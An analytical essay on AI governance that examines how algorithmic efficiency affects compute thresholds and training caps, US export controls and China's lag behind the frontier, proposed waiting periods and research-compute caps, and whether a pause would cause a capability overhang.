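A compute threshold could become less accurate and still cover the developers who matter most. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that cheaper chips and better algorithms have both an access effect, which lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets every developer get more from the same budget, so the largest ones keep reaching new capabilities first. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) described the same two effects for methods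 that need less data.

Suppose three developers can use 10²⁶, 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP to train a model, and a dangerous capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP with today's algorithms. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year and the developers' compute stays the same, the largest developer reaches the capability after 2.1 years, the middle one after 6.3 and the smallest after 10.5. By then, the largest can train a model that would need 10³¹ FLOP with today's algorithms.

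In this example, governments would have about four years between when the capability first appears and when it reaches the middle developer. Pilz and colleagues suggest using that time to test the leading model and build defences with it, for example by finding flaws in software before people can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where a strong protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. They conclude that overseeing the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

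The actual delay has been much shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best publicly available closed models. For each open release, Raschka measured how much earlier a closed model had first reached the same score on an index of tests. Several major open models were about two to six months behind. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can use the model without paying to train it. Theft of a model's weights would have a similar effect.

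Pilz and colleagues also discuss why the gap between large and small developers might widen or narrow. Large developers have raised their budgets faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI described the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. But small developers catch up when a task has a natural ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

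Innovations that help only at scale strengthen the performance effect and weaken the access effect. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, algorithmic progress since 2012 widened the gap in effective compute between a developer with 10¹⁶ FLOP and the developers of notable 2023 models by a factor of nearly 170, on top of the gap in their compute budgets. This makes the largest developers a better target for oversight. But thresholds near the frontier could also become outdated faster than small experiments suggest, because algorithmic progress saves the most compute there.

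Better data may have the opposite effect, since filtering seems to help small runs most. Some dangerous abilities might also never need much compute. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Training a similar tool for designing pathogens would use far less compute than any of the thresholds above.

### Caps on training compute

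A cap forbids training runs above a certain size, rather than just imposing extra duties on them. How much it slows progress depends first on how fast algorithms improve under it. Suppose training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year without a cap and threefold with one, so the cap slows progress to about 41% of its former pace on a logarithmic scale. The figure is 59% if algorithms improve tenfold a year and 22% if they improve 1.57-fold.

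These figures assume that the cap doesn't affect research. That may be roughly right for a cap that applies only to individual runs, because a laboratory could still buy more chips for experiments.

Such a cap might even help research if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model. With the size of runs fixed, a laboratory with enough compute for nine full-scale tests could run 45 if its experiment compute grew fivefold. So if researchers and experiments are strong complements, capping only the largest runs could speed up the search for algorithms that work below the cap. Developers would still lose the gains from algorithms that need larger runs.

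A cap on all the compute a laboratory uses for research would slow algorithmic progress as well as training if compute and researchers are complements. If they are good substitutes, the laboratory could hire more researchers and lose much less progress. Barnett found that about half of 36 past innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. This suggests that even a strict cap would still allow a lot of algorithmic research, although newer innovations have needed far more compute.

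*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) includes a draft treaty that borrows from those on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, has since proposed a broader agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the FLOP used in training runs, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. The agreement would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

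The ban on research addresses the main weakness of a cap, which is that better algorithms would steadily raise the capability available below it. Without a ban, the coalition would have to keep lowering the cap. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the cap would have to fall 100-fold in about four years to hold capability constant. It would eventually cover computers owned by universities and small companies.

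Whether inspectors could enforce the ban depends on how much compute the research needs. If new algorithms need large experiments, inspectors who monitor chips can also detect most of the forbidden research. If a few good researchers can make progress with a handful of chips, inspectors would have to watch people instead, which is much harder and more intrusive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

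### Export controls and the Chinese lag

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. China's response is the closest thing to a test of whether a country can make up for missing chips with better algorithms.

The gap in hardware is large. Cottier and Bye put the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, at roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. In a fuller version of the analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory that AI chips need.

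The gap in models looks small by comparison. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The lag at release has shrunk from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

AI progress has been so fast that even a large compute gap corresponds to a lag of only a few months, so a short Chinese lag doesn't show that better algorithms have replaced most of the missing chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. If effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, a company with equally good algorithms and 3.5 times less compute would be about five and a half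 months behind. A lag of 93 days corresponds to a factor of 2, so on these rough figures, a Chinese developer that far behind has to make up a factor of less than 2 by other means, rather than a factor of 9.

Distillation could easily supply that much. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists three ways Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier: smuggling Nvidia chips, renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and training on the outputs of American models, which is distillation. Because these companies can rent chips abroad, China's domestic hardware is a poor measure of the compute available to them. The trade site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this foreign capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026).

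The comparison also covers only public models, and American companies may reach a given score internally long before they release anything. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, which is longer than the lag Raschka measured.

Having plenty of compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. Amazon, which owns one of the world's largest cloud businesses, released its Ergo model in December 2026, and it was about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Method, data and effort also matter, but comparing two models isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

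If researchers can replace experiment compute, export controls should mainly limit the size of China's training runs, and its models would trail by a fairly steady number of months as long as the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same. If compute and researchers are complements, Chinese laboratories should also find new algorithms more slowly and fall further behind each year. Parrack guesses that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If American algorithms improved threefold a year on their own and Chinese algorithms improved at that slower pace, the efficiency gap would widen about 1.7-fold a year.

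The lag hasn't widened in this way. That could mean researchers substitute well for compute, but it could equally mean published papers, distillation and theft spread new ideas fast enough to keep the chip shortage from widening it. Parekh reports that in November 2026 the US government and American laboratories moved to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. If the blocks hold, the lag over the next year will be better evidence than anything available now, although it will be hard to tell which of the three mattered most.

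Automated research strengthens the case for export controls whether or not labour and compute are good substitutes. If they are, a country with many human researchers can partly make up for a lack of chips. But once AI systems do most of the research, labour also requires chips, so a shortage limits both inputs. Parrack adds that chips determine how many AI workers a country can run in its economy and armed forces. Even with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many.

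Supporters of the controls point to how much computing power China would gain without them. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations argues that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so the projected rentals for 2027 would supply nearly as much computing power as those sales. Controls that cover sales but not rentals therefore leave a large gap.

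### Limits on research itself

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes slowing the research loop directly. Amodei wants a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would also keep export controls. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies three bills Amodei supports for restraining China, including one on chip security.

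The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

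Two analyses use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of a waiting period. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are modest because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

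A waiting period reduces the quality of AI labour but not the compute available for experiments. It should therefore slow research less if compute is already the scarce input, and more if labour can easily replace compute. However, skill at choosing experiments acts like extra experiment compute, so keeping a more skilful model out of research would slow progress even in a laboratory with too few chips.

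In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting compute instead. Each company could use only a limited share of its compute, for example 15%, to improve capabilities. The rest would go to customers, safety research and other work. Companies would log what their chips do, and outside auditors would check the records. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

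A simple calculation gives a similar answer. In their example of a company's current spending, 64% of compute goes to research on capabilities. Reducing that share to 15% cuts the compute for this research by a factor of 4.3. If compute alone limits research, the cut eventually delays progress by the time compute takes to grow 4.3-fold, which is about 11 months if compute grows fivefold a year and 19 months if it grows 2.5-fold. The delay would be shorter if human researchers can replace much of the missing compute.

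Unlike a cap on training runs, a cap on AI R&D compute covers experiments, data generation and the AI systems that do the research. It limits both experiment compute and AI labour, so it depends less on how well one replaces the other. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge such caps to be as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The cap would slow research immediately, while the benefits of a waiting period would last longer.

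Companies could exploit the definition of capabilities research, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count such work toward the cap but acknowledge many difficult cases. The cap would also miss algorithms that researchers work out with very little compute.

How much time a national slowdown can gain depends on what happens abroad. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This makes sense if distillation explains much of why China is only a short way behind. But American companies would need good security throughout the slowdown. Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that someone could steal a company's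 algorithms and use them to cause harm even if the company never built a dangerous model. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China.

### Would a pause only delay a jump?

Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. A common version of this worry is the overhang argument. During a pause on large training runs, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, developers can use all the accumulated chips and algorithms at once, so capabilities jump and society has less time to adapt than it would with steady progress.

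Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of how this could happen. In Lifland's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. He thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

The size of the jump would depend on what the pause stops. Suppose the pause lasts two years, and that without it algorithms would improve threefold a year and the supply of chips would grow 2.5-fold a year. For a pause that stops chip production, assume also that compute is the only input limiting research and that φ is 0.5, close to the estimate for chess engines.

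| What stops for two years | Growth in chips | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Possible jump in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 6.3-fold | 9-fold | 56-fold |
| Large runs and new chips | none | 4.4-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Large runs, new chips and research | none | none | none |

In the first case, the pause keeps less capable models in use for two years but leaves effective compute on the same long-run path. The second case illustrates the usual reply to the overhang argument, which is that if ideas depend on experiments, stopping the growth of compute also slows the discovery of ideas, and a much smaller overhang builds up. Researchers also can't confirm that a method works in very large runs without doing such runs, so some of the ninefold gain in the first case might not hold at full scale. Chip makers might also invest less if their customers couldn't use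 the chips for larger models.

This reply is weaker if algorithms can improve without more compute. During a software intelligence explosion, freezing the supply of chips would not prevent an overhang, and only a limit on research could.

Larsen and Dean's plan would have the same problem if it ended suddenly. Their cap on research compute slows algorithmic progress, but companies keep their chips and use them for other work. A company that went from using 15% of its compute for research back to 64% would have 4.3 times as much research compute almost overnight. Regulators could avoid most of that jump by raising the cap in steps, if they could still enforce it.
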